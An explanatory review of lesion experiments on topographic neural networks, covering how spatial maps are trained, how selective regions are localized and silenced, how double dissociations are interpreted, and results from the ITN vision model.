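# Lesioning contiguous regions of topographic neural networks to test whether capabilities are localized

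## What is a topographic network, and what does it mean to lesion a region of it?

A topographic neural network is an artificial neural network whose units have fixed places on a two-dimensional sheet, and which is trained in a way that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. A unit is one artificial neuron, or one coordinate of the activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer passes on. After training, the units usually form a map on the sheet, with those that respond to faces, for example, in some patches and those that respond to scenes in others. To lesion the network is to silence or remove some of its units and then measure what it can no longer do. Lesioning one contiguous patch resembles a stroke or a surgical cut, and tests whether the network loses one ability or gets a little worse at everything.

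Ordinary networks have no contiguous regions to lesion, because their units have no spatial layout. If you shuffle the units of a fully connected layer and keep each unit's connections, the network still computes the same function, so "the region around unit 40" means nothing. Convolutional networks arrange units by image position, but the different feature detectors at each position are in no particular order.

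### Why brains suggested a sheet

The cortex is a folded sheet in which nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things. *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews the two best-known examples in vision. In the primary visual cortex, where cortical processing of images begins, neurons' preferred edge orientation changes smoothly across the surface, except at pinwheel-like points where all orientations meet. Further along the visual pathway, neurons that prefer the same category, such as faces, places, limbs or written words, cluster in patches.

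The usual explanation is that long nerve fibres take up space and energy, so placing neurons with related jobs close together saves both. Learning also matters. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, note that monkeys raised without seeing faces never developed face patches, and that people who have not learned to read lack word-selective regions. A general learning system with constrained wiring might therefore develop such patches without a built-in face module. Researchers first built topographic networks largely to test that idea.

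### How training produces a smooth map

The most common method adds a correlation loss to the training objective. Take a neighbourhood of the sheet and a batch of inputs. For every pair of units in the neighbourhood, compute r, the correlation between their activations across the batch: 1 if they rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated. For the same pair, compute a closeness score d = 1/(1 + distance), which is ½ for immediate neighbours and ¼ for units three steps apart. Then correlate the list of r values with the list of d values:

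total loss = task loss + α × ½ [1 − corr(r, d)]

The spatial part is 0 when similarity follows closeness perfectly, ½ when the two are unrelated, and 1 when more distant pairs are more alike. The constant α sets the weight of the spatial part relative to the task.

Margalit and colleagues used this loss, without the factor of ½, in the TDANN (Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network), a ResNet-18 image network with a separate sheet for each convolutional layer except the first. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language. TopoLM is a 12-block transformer in the style of GPT-2 small, and the 784 units of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer sit on a 28 × 28 grid. The model scrambles the grid positions differently in every layer, because otherwise it could satisfy the loss simply by passing one spatial pattern from layer to layer.

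*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes Topo-Omni, the largest model of this family. It was made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing network for video, sound and text. Its vision, audio and language layers share one continuous sheet. After each layer, a learned projection maps the activations onto the sheet and an approximate inverse maps them back, so the computation passes through the sheet and an intervention there affects the output. Each unit of Topo-Omni is therefore a learned mixture of the original model's coordinates, though the projection starts out close to the identity.

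All three models compute the loss only within neighbourhoods, because comparing every pair of units would take too much computation. *Beyond topography* (2025) classes the TDANN's constraint as global because it rewards distant units for being unlike as well as near ones for being alike, while AlKhamissi and colleagues describe their sampled version as free of global constraints. The two descriptions are compatible, because the loss pushes the farther pairs within a neighbourhood to be less alike but never compares units at opposite ends of the sheet. The loss therefore doesn't force all the face units into a single patch. Several patches satisfy it just as well (TopoLM does develop several separate language-selective clusters), and a lesion of one patch would leave the others intact.

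A different method penalises differences between neighbours' weights instead of their activity. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, built the All-TNN (all-topographic neural network), an image classifier that drops the convolutional practice of copying the same detector to every image position. Its smoothness loss is the average cosine distance, which measures how much two lists of numbers differ in direction, between each unit's incoming weights and those of its neighbours. Lu and colleagues chose to compare weights because neighbouring units with similar weights detect similar features and so have correlated activity, whereas units with correlated activity may detect different features. For example, detectors for keyboards and for computer mice would fire together because both objects turn up on desks. Lesioning a patch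 that grew out of correlated activity may therefore disrupt several functions that happen to co-occur in the training data.

*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) also smooths the weights. Its loss shrinks the sheet of weights threefold in each direction, enlarges it again, and penalizes differences between the original and this blurred copy. The resulting models, also called TopoNets, are two sizes of ResNet, a vision transformer, and two small GPT-style language models. In the language models, only the first layer of each feed-forward module has a sheet, so even a large lesion of the sheet leaves attention untouched.

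Closest to the biological argument is a direct wiring cost. The ITN (Interactive Topographic Network) of Blauch and colleagues puts three layers, meant to stand for successive parts of the high-level visual cortex, on top of a conventional image network. Each layer is a grid of typically 32 × 32 positions, with excitatory and inhibitory units on parallel sheets. Every connection with weight w and length D adds

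D² × w² / (1 + w²)

to the loss. With the side of the sheet as the unit of length, a connection of weight 1 costs 0.005 if it spans a tenth of the sheet and 0.125 if it spans half of it, which is 25 times as much for five times the length. The second factor levels off at 1, so strengthening an already strong connection adds little. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan had proposed a penalty of this form in 1992 for a small network. On natural images, Blauch and colleagues found that it was not enough by itself. A clear map needed restrictions on the sign of the connections as well, above all the rule that connections from one layer to the next can only excite. Units that draw excitation from the same nearby sources end up with similar responses, which a cost on length alone does not guarantee.

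The last method produces smoothness by restricting which units can connect, without a spatial penalty. In a transformer, attention compares a "query" vector from one word with a "key" vector from another to set how much information flows between them. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) arranges the queries and keys on grids and matches each key unit with a local pool of query units instead of a single one. It also replaces the fully connected layer at the end of attention with one that links only nearby units. The full-size Topoformer is a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words.

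Each of these models organises its map during training. One can also take a finished network and merely sort its units onto a sheet, but as Deb and colleagues point out, the representation then stays what it was before. A lesion of a sorted map is a test of the ordinary network in a new arrangement. In a jointly trained network the map may have changed what the units compute, and a fair test needs a non-topographic control, meaning the same network trained in the same way without the spatial term. The controls also give the price of the map:

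| Model | Source of the map | Score with map | Score of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITN | wiring cost and sign rules | accuracy changed very little as the cost rose | – |
| TDANN | correlation loss | 43.9% (object categories) | 48.5% |
| All-TNN | neighbouring weights (α = 10) | 36.0% (object categories) | 36.9% |
| TopoNets | blurred copy of the weights | about 3% below control (one ResNet-18) | – |
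| Topoformer | local connections | 75.3 (GLUE language tasks) | 76.9 |
| TopoLM | correlation loss | 3.075 (prediction loss, lower is better) | 2.966 |
| Topo-Omni | correlation loss | 43.8% (OmniBench, mixed media) | 43.7% |

Scores can be compared only within a row. The gaps are small except for the TDANN. This matters for the lesion experiments, because a network would be a poor subject if the spatial term had already removed much of its ability.

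### Localizers and selectivity

Researchers must find the face region before they can lesion it. Neuroscientists do this by showing a person in a scanner faces and other images, such as household objects, and marking the tissue that responds more to the faces. The set of contrasting stimuli is called a localizer, and it works the same way on a network. Margalit and colleagues ran 1,440 grey images of faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects through the TDANN. Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM 160 sentences and 160 strings of made-up words, taken from a standard test for the human language areas.

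Each unit then gets a selectivity score for how much more strongly it responds to one category than to the others. Suppose a unit's activation averages 2.0 over 100 face images and 1.4 over 100 object images, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both sets. One common score, d′, divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, which gives 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. Another, the t-statistic, divides the difference by its uncertainty, which gives 0.6 / √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 4.2. With 400 images of each kind, d′ would still be 0.6, but t would double to about 8.5. A high t can therefore result from a strong preference or from a large number of images.

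This matters because researchers define regions by applying a cut-off to these scores. Margalit and colleagues counted a unit as selective above t = 4 when they measured how much regions overlap. Rathi and colleagues kept every unit whose preference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues took a fixed share of the most selective units. The unit in the example would pass the t = 4 cut-off, but if its responses follow a bell curve, a random object will still excite it more than a random face about one time in three. A "face-selective" unit responds more strongly to faces on average, and many such units also carry information about other things. In Topo-Omni the reported d′ is 0.36 for the face region and 1.39 for the language network, so regions with the same kind of label can differ considerably in how selective they are.

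A region's borders also depend on the contrast used to define it. Topo-Omni's object region comes from comparing objects with words, and its scene region from comparing scenes with objects. Changing the comparison category will remove some units from the region and add others.

### How a lesion is made

The simplest lesion sets the chosen units' activations to zero for every input, but zero is not always a neutral value. If a unit's activation normally sits near 5.0 and varies by 0.2 around it, later layers have adapted to that level and never received a zero from that unit in training. Some of the resulting damage then comes from the unfamiliar value rather than the missing information. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs avoids much of this, because the unit keeps its usual level but no longer varies with the input. Where a layer rescales its activity to a standard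 average and spread, as transformer layers do, silencing a large region can also shift the values of units outside it.

Deleting weights makes the change permanent. Removing all of a unit's outgoing connections has the same effect as zeroing its activation, but removing only the incoming ones leaves the unit at a constant value that depends on its bias term (the fixed number it adds to its input). Permanence matters little for studying a network, but it matters to anyone who wants to give other people the network without some ability, because a silenced activation is easy to switch back on.

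Topo-Omni's suppression experiments used a milder intervention than fully silencing units. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the target units' average activations over face stimuli and subtracted their average over all other categories. The result is a "face direction", the shift in activity that separates faces from the rest. They then subtracted this direction from the units' activations for every input. The units stay active, and because every input receives the same shift, their activations still differ between a picture of a hand and a picture of a kitchen. Good performance on the other categories is therefore weaker evidence of a separate face region than it would be after full silencing.

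The experimenter also has to choose which units to silence. A focal lesion silences every unit within a contiguous area. In the ITN version, the experimenter slightly smooths the selectivity map, finds the peak for faces, and silences, for example, the nearest 20% of units. On a sheet of 1,024 units, that is about 205 units in a disc with a radius of eight. The lesion includes any units in the disc that aren't selective for faces and misses face-selective units in a second patch elsewhere. A selectivity-ordered lesion ranks all units by their face score and silences the top 205 wherever they are. If the map is smooth and the face region is roughly round, the two lesions silence nearly the same units. The more their effects differ, the less the region on the sheet coincides with the units that face recognition depends on.

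Only the selectivity-ordered lesion can be applied directly to a non-topographic control, because the control's face-preferring units are scattered and a disc on an arbitrary grid is effectively a random sample. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that compact clusters make an intervention anatomically targeted, but grant that localizers permit similar ablations in networks without a map. They target the top 10% of units within the region identified by the localizer, an approach that falls between the two kinds of lesion.

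A selectivity map shows where units respond to faces, and a lesion tests whether the network needs those units to recognise faces. Later layers may not use a strongly face-selective unit, or may get the same information from elsewhere on the sheet, in which case silencing it does not impair recognition. A unit with no average preference for faces may still carry the detail that distinguishes one face from another, but a localizer will miss it because it compares only category averages. In Topoformer, units with strongly significant preferences for sentences about animate or inanimate things form clear patches, yet Binhuraib and colleagues report that the average activity patterns for the two kinds of sentence are highly similar. The patches mark a small difference within a largely shared response, and a lesion is needed to find out whether the network depends on that difference.

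## What pattern of damage would show that a capability is localized?

A capability is localized if silencing one region of the sheet destroys it and silencing other regions leaves it intact. That region may still support other capabilities, so being localized is different from having a region dedicated to it. Davies's *Double Dissociation* traces this distinction to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 was asking what damage to the brain's temporal lobes shows about vision. If a lesion wipes out a network's face recognition, the experimenter has to lesion other regions and find face recognition unharmed to show that it is localized. Testing other capabilities after the original lesion shows whether the region is dedicated to faces. A selective deficit after a single lesion is therefore evidence that the region is dedicated, but it doesn't establish that face recognition is localized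 there.

### Measuring the loss

Raw accuracy misleads because tasks differ in how well a network can do by guessing. A fairer measure divides the drop by the distance the score could have fallen:

loss = (intact score − lesioned score) / (intact score − chance score)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a task with two possible answers, where chance is 50%, the network loses 20 of its 40 percentage points above chance, or half. On a task with 100 possible answers, where chance is 1%, the same fall is a loss of 20 of 89 points, or 22%.

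The target loss is this number for the capability that the lesion was aimed at. Collateral damage is the same number for each of the other capabilities. If a lesion halves one of ten other capabilities and spares the remaining nine, the average collateral damage is only 5%, so the worst case should be reported alongside the average. Dividing target loss by average collateral damage gives a convenient ratio, but a ratio of 20 can mean 100% against 5% or 2% against 0.1%, and the second is barely an effect. Researchers who inactivate small areas of monkey cortex use a sparsity index, which is high when most of the loss is in a few tasks. This index can also be high when the loss is tiny, so the size of the loss should be reported with it.

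All these figures describe one lesion of one size. Measuring how loss grows with lesion size is more informative, as Karl Lashley's experiments on rats showed around 1930. In the results Davies quotes, rats lost a learned brightness discrimination only after injury to the visual cortex. Damage to any part of the cortex impaired their memory of a complex maze if the lesion covered more than 15% of the cortex, but they still remembered a simpler maze after lesions of up to 50%. Teuber suggested that any sizeable lesion might have two effects, a specific one that depends on its location and a general one that depends on its size.

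If a lesion to the sheet has a specific effect, plotting the loss of each capability against lesion size shows a gap between the target's curve and the others. In a sharp deficit, the target's curve climbs to nearly 100% while the others stay close to zero over a wide range of lesion sizes. In a graded deficit, the other curves also climb but lag behind the target's. If all the curves rise together, the lesion's location made no difference.

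### What a smooth map predicts

A simple calculation illustrates what to expect from a map without borders. It assumes that a capability's loss is proportional to the share of its contribution that the lesion removes.

Let the contributions to capability A form a two-dimensional Gaussian on the sheet, a round hill that is highest at the centre and falls away smoothly, with width (standard deviation) s. Capability B has an identical hill centred 3s away. Silence a disc of radius r centred on A. Adding up the hill ring by ring, from the centre outwards, gives the share of A inside the disc:

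share of A removed = 1 − exp(−r² / 2s²)

B's share has no such simple formula, because the disc is off-centre for B, but it is easy to compute numerically.

| Radius of disc | A removed | B removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0s | 39% | 1% | 36 |
| 1.5s | 68% | 4% | 17 |
| 2.0s | 86% | 11% | 7.6 |
| 2.5s | 96% | 25% | 3.9 |
| 3.03s | 99% | 45% | 2.2 |

Removing the last part of A does by far the most damage to B. Up to a radius of 2s, the lesion removes about one point of B for every eight points of A. Widening it to 3.03s removes another 12 or 13 points of A and 33 more of B, or nearly three points of B for each point of A. This happens because A's thin outer slopes extend in every direction, including over B, and a disc wide enough to cover them has an edge that passes through B's centre.

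A better-shaped lesion reduces the damage to B but does not eliminate it. Under the same assumptions, the way to remove a given share of A with the least damage to B is to silence units in order of how much they contribute to A relative to B. On this sheet, that means silencing everything on A's side of a straight line between the two hills. Removing 99% of A this way still removes 25% of B. It also silences anything else on A's side of the line.

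Smoothness doesn't rule out a sharp deficit, though. If B's centre is 5s away instead of 3s, the disc that removes 99% of A removes only about 2% of B. The sharpness depends on how far apart the hills are relative to their width. A map of selectivity on the sheet gives only a rough idea of that, because selectivity is not the same as contribution.

### How the readout bends the curves

Real networks rarely lose performance in proportion to what a lesion removes, because the layers after the lesion turn the surviving activity into an answer that is either right or wrong.

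Suppose this readout works perfectly as long as at least half of a capability's contribution survives, and fails completely below that. On the sheet with hills 3s apart, A now fails once the disc's radius exceeds about 1.2s, and B fails only once it exceeds about 3.2s. Any lesion between those sizes causes total loss of A and no loss of B. An experimenter who tested only a radius of 2s would therefore report a sharp deficit, even though the map has no borders.

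Redundancy can produce the opposite error. If a tenth of A's contribution is enough for normal performance, a lesion of radius 2s leaves A apparently unharmed, because 14% of the contribution survives. Increasing the radius to about 2.15s makes the whole capability fail. An experimenter who stopped at 2s would conclude that A is located elsewhere, even though the lesion had destroyed most of what supports it. Lashley's simple maze may be an example, since a rat could lose half its cortex and still run it.

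Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* shows the mechanism in a small network with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units. As he removed connections, the summed input to the output units shrank smoothly towards zero. Accuracy held up until that sum crossed the threshold for a correct response, and items that had started far from the threshold failed last. A lesion experiment can guard against both errors by recording a continuous quantity alongside accuracy, such as the margin by which the correct answer outscores the next-best answer. If the margin for B shrinks steadily while its accuracy stays at 100%, the lesion is causing collateral damage to B.

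Lesion results are also harder to interpret when a capability depends on several areas in combination. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, simulated a function on a 42 × 42 grid that needed area A and either B or C. They scattered 400 elliptical lesions over the grid, counted an area as lost if a lesion covered a tenth of it, and then tested each grid point separately for an association with the deficit. When the lesions' orientation also varied with their position, as natural lesions tend to follow a pattern, the test identified a highly significant region that was very different from the true one. An experimenter who chooses where to place the lesions can avoid that bias, but substitutes remain a problem because silencing B alone does nothing as long as C works. Since the correlation loss allows several patches for one category, a null result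 from silencing one patch means little until someone has silenced the patches together.

### Control lesions

A large target loss after one lesion might mean only that the target is fragile. Bullinaria removed connections from his network at random, yet the first items it lost were the ones it had learned last and least securely. A vision network that has to tell 100 similar faces apart may likewise lose faces before broad object categories, wherever it is damaged.

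Comparing lesions of the same size and shape in different places can show whether a capability is localized. Plaut and Behrmann, in *Complementary neural representations for faces and words*, did this systematically in a small simulation. Their network recognised 34 schematic faces, 40 three-letter words and 9 houses through two intermediate layers of 64 units, one for each half of the brain. Each layer was a strip 32 columns long, and learning was strongest on connections from the part of the visual field directly below a unit. Only the left half also had to connect words to language. They removed three adjacent columns, six units in all, and moved this gap along each strip in turn.

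A lesion near the centre of vision on the left impaired performance on words most and faces more mildly. In the matching place on the right, it impaired faces most and words less. Further out on the right, houses suffered most. Because lesions of the same size affected different categories in different places, the pattern cannot be fully explained by some categories being more fragile than others. The deficits were still graded, since the worst loss always came with a milder one in another category. This is a toy network with very few units, so it shows that a bias towards local connections can produce such a pattern, but provides little evidence about how large the side effects would be in a modern network.

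Moving the lesion many times also shows what to expect by chance. *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to patients. Its method looks for brain regions connected to the lesions of most people who share a symptom, then moves every lesion to random positions 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape, to measure how much overlap arises by chance. Eleven lesions linked to migraine showed high overlap before this test, but no region survived it. The same control takes little compute on an artificial sheet. A disc of radius eight fits entirely inside a 32 × 32 sheet in only a few hundred positions, so one can try them all and see where the face region ranks.

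Cui and colleagues also compare each symptom with a closely related one instead of a mixed pool of unrelated conditions. The equivalent for a face lesion is to test bodies and animals as well as, say, buildings. Collateral damage is most likely in the capabilities closest to the target, and it will go unnoticed if they aren't tested.

Silencing an equal number of scattered units addresses a different objection, that losing that many units anywhere would have done the same damage. In the Gaussian example, on a sheet 10s wide, the disc of radius 2s covers about 13% of the units. Silencing the disc removed 86% of A and 11% of B, whereas silencing 13% of the units at random would remove roughly 13% of each. The contrast may be even larger in a trained network, because neighbouring units on a topographic sheet respond alike. A scattered lesion therefore leaves near-copies of most of the units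 it removes, while a focal lesion removes the copies too. A bigger loss from the focal lesion is good evidence that units with similar functions are close together, but it doesn't show that those units serve only one capability.

Removing the same number of units in order of selectivity, regardless of location, shows how much of the effect depends on where the units are. This is also the lesion to repeat on the non-topographic control. If the control loses face recognition just as selectively, that ability was already separable in the ordinary network, and the spatial term only gathered the relevant units together. For a fair comparison, both networks must start with similar accuracy and lose the same share of units from the same layer.

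The method of damage also needs to stay constant. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) observe that modellers have removed units, removed connections, scaled weights and added noise, often assuming that these methods are equivalent. Bullinaria found that most of them produced similar overall patterns, but the rates at which different kinds of item failed depended on the method, which is enough to change which deficit looks larger.

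Very small networks also give unreliable answers. Early simulations produced striking selective deficits because individual hidden units contributed so much to the output that each was practically a module. When Bullinaria and Nick Chater scaled such networks up, losses in one direction disappeared and only the ordinary fragility effect remained. Bullinaria checks for this problem by comparing each unit's contribution to an output with the total input to that output. The ratio should be well below one, which can take tens or hundreds of times more hidden units than the task strictly needs.

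### Double dissociation

Teuber's answer to the problem of fragile tasks was the double dissociation, in which one patient fails at task II but performs normally at task I, and another patient, with damage in a different place, shows the reverse. If task II were simply harder, the second patient, who failed at task I, should have failed at task II as well. For a sheet, a lesion at one site must destroy performance on faces and spare performance on scenes, and an equal lesion at another site must do the opposite.

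Two levels of damage to a single system can look like a double dissociation. Suppose performance on task I stays at 100% until half the system is destroyed and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. A patient with 30% damage might score 100 on task I and 70 on task II, while a patient with 80% damage might score 5 and 20. Each patient is better at a different task, yet nothing in the system is specialised. Davies credits the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice with the safeguard of comparing the patients on each task instead of the tasks within each patient. In a real double dissociation, each patient outperforms the other on one task, but here the first patient scores higher on both. Experimenters who lesion networks can make this false pattern less likely by using lesions of equal size.

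Many people long took a proper double dissociation as proof of separate modules, components that each do one job. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced one in a network without such modules. The network read 40 words by mapping letters to meaning and then meaning to sound. Extra "clean-up" units pulled a roughly correct meaning towards an exact one. According to Bullinaria, removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words such as "fact", while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up because they had more features of meaning in this network. Both sets of connections helped read both kinds of word, to different degrees.

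Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is partly about vocabulary, since one could call the two damaged sites modules. But Plaut also compared many lesions of equal severity, and their effects varied enough that he warned against drawing conclusions from single cases. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, found further support for this warning in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. After damage between letters and meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer impaired only concrete words. Their criterion sets no minimum size for a difference, so some of the reversals may be slight. Still, an experimenter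 who reported only one copy that did worse on abstract words and one that did worse on concrete words could present a double dissociation caused by luck. A lesion study should therefore repeat its lesions on several separately trained networks and report the full range of results.

Topographic maps are a more direct counterexample. Shallice, quoted by Davies, describes two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other shows the opposite. Nobody would say that separate subsystems handle the two distances, because the patients have damage at different points of one continuous map. The same is true of the two Gaussian hills. A disc of radius 2s centred on A removes 86% of A and 11% of B, and the same disc centred on B does the reverse, although no boundary separates them.

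Chater argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks could share almost all their machinery and differ in only one tiny component each, yet damage to those components would produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but this doesn't show that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Similarly, if removing a small patch of a sheet abolishes face recognition, the patch might just be somewhere face information has to pass through, with most of the relevant processing spread out elsewhere.

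Researchers who reason from brain damage also usually assume that its effects are local, meaning that the undamaged parts carry on as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argues that this is probably false in general, because the parts of the brain interact. She also argues that dropping the assumption leads to more plausible conclusions about three well-known disorders, one of them a loss of face recognition. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, argues that the problem is strong modularity instead. For artificial networks, the dispute has a fairly clear resolution. Unless someone retrains the network after the lesion, every surviving weight keeps its exact value, so in that sense locality holds by construction. The lesion affects only the activity of later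 units, by changing their input.

The double dissociation still has value despite these objections. Davies replies to the critics that no scientific evidence proves a theory by logic alone, and that a double dissociation, like other good evidence, shifts support from some explanations to others. His example is the memory patients HM and KF. After surgery, HM could hold a few digits in mind but could not form new long-term memories, which fit the view that everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. KF could barely repeat two digits but learned new material normally, which that view could not explain. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, goes further and defends a modular reading of many such cases because they agree with findings from healthy people. Chater, despite his doubts, grants that even a single dissociation is a strong constraint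 if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

A focal lesion at site A on the sheet might impair one capability more, while an equal lesion at site B impairs the other more. If this pattern recurred across several trained networks, it would be strong evidence against both capabilities being spread evenly, and against their drawing on one shared resource and differing only in how fragile they are. The capabilities could still occupy separate patches, occupy overlapping regions whose importance fades gradually, or share a system that has small parts specific to each. Moving the lesion from A to B in small steps could help distinguish separate patches from overlapping regions, since the losses should change abruptly at a border between patches and gradually where regions overlap. The lesioned disc has to be small, because a wide one blurs even a sharp border over its own diameter, but in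 a highly redundant network a small disc may cause no measurable loss.

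## What happens when a contiguous region of a topographic vision network is silenced?

Silencing a disc of units in the ITN most impairs its recognition of the kind of image that region prefers, and impairs recognition of other kinds less. Blauch and colleagues found this by making lesions of equal size at the centres of the network's face, object and scene regions. Lu and colleagues lesioned the All-TNN to test whether it needs the parts of its sheet where neighbouring units are nearly identical, and they measured only its overall accuracy.

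### The ITN's task and its map

An image first passes through a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that Blauch and colleagues had trained on equal numbers of face, object and scene images and then left fixed. The signal then passes through the three areas with sheets, named posterior, central and anterior after successive parts of the inferotemporal cortex, which recognises faces and objects in primates. A final layer has one output unit per category and takes input only from the anterior area, so no information can bypass a lesion there.

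Units in these areas receive input from their own area as well as from the one below, and the network runs for several time steps on each image. At every step,

new activity = (1 − k) × old activity + k × (input from the same area + input from the area below)

where k is a constant that sets how quickly activity changes. Each area also rescales its activity to a standard mean and spread, adds a learned bias to each unit, and turns negative values into zeros. Zero is therefore an ordinary value for these units, which makes silencing them less disruptive than it would be in a network whose units are always active. But a silenced unit also stops sending input to its neighbours, so a lesion can change the activity of units outside it.

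Blauch and colleagues trained the three areas on 100 faces, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene, with 500 training images per category. The network had to identify the individual person or the specific kind of object or scene, which is much harder than telling faces from non-faces. On new images from the same categories, it correctly identified 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes. Other image networks are also least accurate on scenes, so Blauch and colleagues attribute the gap to the images rather than the ITN's design.

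The anterior area developed a smooth map with a region each for faces, objects and scenes. A unit counted as selective for one of these domains if it responded more to that domain than to the other two in a t-test, at p < 0.001. A unit can therefore be selective for two domains at once. For example, if its average responses are 3.0 to faces, 2.5 to objects and 0 to scenes, it responds more to faces than to objects and scenes on average (3.0 against 1.25), and more to objects than to faces and scenes on average (2.5 against 1.5). A lesion aimed at the units that prefer faces may well include some that are also selective for another domain.

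Blauch and colleagues also measured how well they could tell categories apart, such as a hammer from a screwdriver, using only the activity in small patches of the sheet, each containing a tenth of the units. Patches in the object region did best with objects, and likewise for the other domains, but every patch gave results well above chance for all three. Any lesion would therefore destroy some information about every domain, though this would lower the network's accuracy only if the output units use that information. For each domain, the output weights were largest where the domain's average response was largest (correlation above 0.7 in all three), but the output units could still have smaller weights elsewhere.

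### Discs centred on faces, objects and scenes

Blauch and colleagues made their focal lesions in the anterior area and held the silenced units at zero at every time step. They centred each disc-shaped lesion on a domain's selectivity peak to imitate patients with the most specific deficits possible. They compared accuracy on each domain with the intact network's accuracy on the same domain. This comparison gives a result close to the chance-corrected loss, because guessing among at least 100 categories succeeds at most 1% of the time.

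With 20% of the units silenced, each lesion significantly impaired performance in all three domains, but significantly more in its own domain than in the others. An earlier draft of the paper showed the same pattern at 30%. The worst-affected domain depended on the lesion site, so the pattern can't be due simply to some tasks being more fragile than others. The result meets the main requirement for a double dissociation, with three sites instead of two.

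The size of the side effects is less clear, because the written results give significance levels and show the sizes only in charts. With this many test images, even a very small loss can be statistically significant. If Blauch and colleagues used all 10,000 validation images in a domain, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 81.8% would be about 0.8 percentage points, so they could detect a drop of just over one point. Sheedy (2022), in *Deep Learning Model Simulates Brain Topography*, quotes Blauch calling the damage to other domains "small compared to the preferred domain".

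The margins of error also cover only variation between trials on a trained network, so they don't show how much the losses would differ if the network were retrained. Blauch and colleagues found that regions for the three domains form reliably from different random starting weights, although in different places on the sheet. It is reasonable to expect the ranking of the losses to hold up too, but the ratio of target loss to collateral damage might vary.

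### Does the spillover come from the shape of the lesion?

A disc-shaped lesion could damage other domains even if the face region were a strict module, whose units serve only faces, because the module might not be round. If a face module of 205 units were an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, a disc with the same area and centre would cover only 78% of it. The other 22% of the disc, about 44 units, would fall on neighbouring regions. The experimenter would see a large loss for faces and a mild one for objects, as in a graded map.

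Blauch and colleagues tested this explanation with selectivity-ordered lesions, again of 20% of the units. In the example, such a lesion would silence only the ellipse, so the damage to objects should disappear. In the ITN, the chosen domain again lost most, but the other two still had smaller, significant losses. They concluded that imperfectly shaped regions may account for some of the spillover from the discs but not all of it.

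This is why they call the network highly specialised but not strictly modular. Removing the units most selective for faces made object recognition worse, so at least some of those units also contribute to it. If they formed a face module, removing them would have left object recognition intact. In Sheedy's article, Blauch describes the network as "one system with internal specialization" rather than a set of independent modules. By the definitions used here, the deficit is graded. AlKhamissi and colleagues, by contrast, report that face recognition in Topo-Omni depended on its face region and not on the other category regions.

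The earlier draft reported that at 20%, selectivity-ordered lesions caused smaller deficits than discs in both the preferred domain and the others, whereas the published version describes the effects of the two as similar. If a lesion does less damage in every domain, its smaller side effects may not mean that it was more selective. A fair comparison would measure collateral damage at the same level of target loss, for example by enlarging the selectivity-ordered lesion until it impaired faces as much as the disc did.

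Silencing a disc of units can impair face recognition more than silencing the most face-selective units, probably because the disc also includes nearby units that are less selective but help to tell the 100 faces apart.

### Why the spillover might persist

The simplest explanation is that the domains share features. Blauch and colleagues found a pattern of weights on the sheet that separated animate from inanimate objects with a discriminability of 0.92. Most of the pattern lay in the object region, but part of it, on the animate side, extended into the face region. If the output units use those weights, a face lesion should impair recognition of dogs more than recognition of clocks. The main lesion results would not show this difference because they average over all 100 kinds of object.

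Another possibility is that the silenced units only helped to regulate the units that represent objects. In a recurrent area, a face unit can excite or inhibit its neighbours during object recognition, and removing it would disturb them. The earlier draft contains some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Blauch and colleagues made selectivity-ordered face lesions in two simplified networks, one of which had no learned connections within an area. Specialisation was still graded in both, though the deficits at 20% were somewhat weaker than in the main network.

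In those two networks, losses in all three domains grew as the lesion increased from 20% to 30% and then to 40% of the units. Blauch and colleagues took this as strong evidence of partly overlapping representations, but the first increase is better evidence than the second. If three strict modules divided the sheet evenly, each would have about 341 of the 1,024 units. A 40% lesion covers 410 units and would have to extend into a second module, so some collateral damage is expected even if the modules are strict. A 30% lesion covers 307 units and would still fit inside one module, so the growth in losses from 20% to 30% is harder to reconcile with strict modules, unless the face module was much smaller than the other two.

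Some of the overlap may also come from how Blauch and colleagues trained the network. At each time step, they multiplied every connection by a random factor between zero and two. They report that this noise encourages a more distributed representation and helps maps form, although it isn't required for them. Because the noise makes every connection unreliable, training should favor spreading information across many of them. An ITN trained without noise might show less overlap, or it might just be more fragile everywhere.

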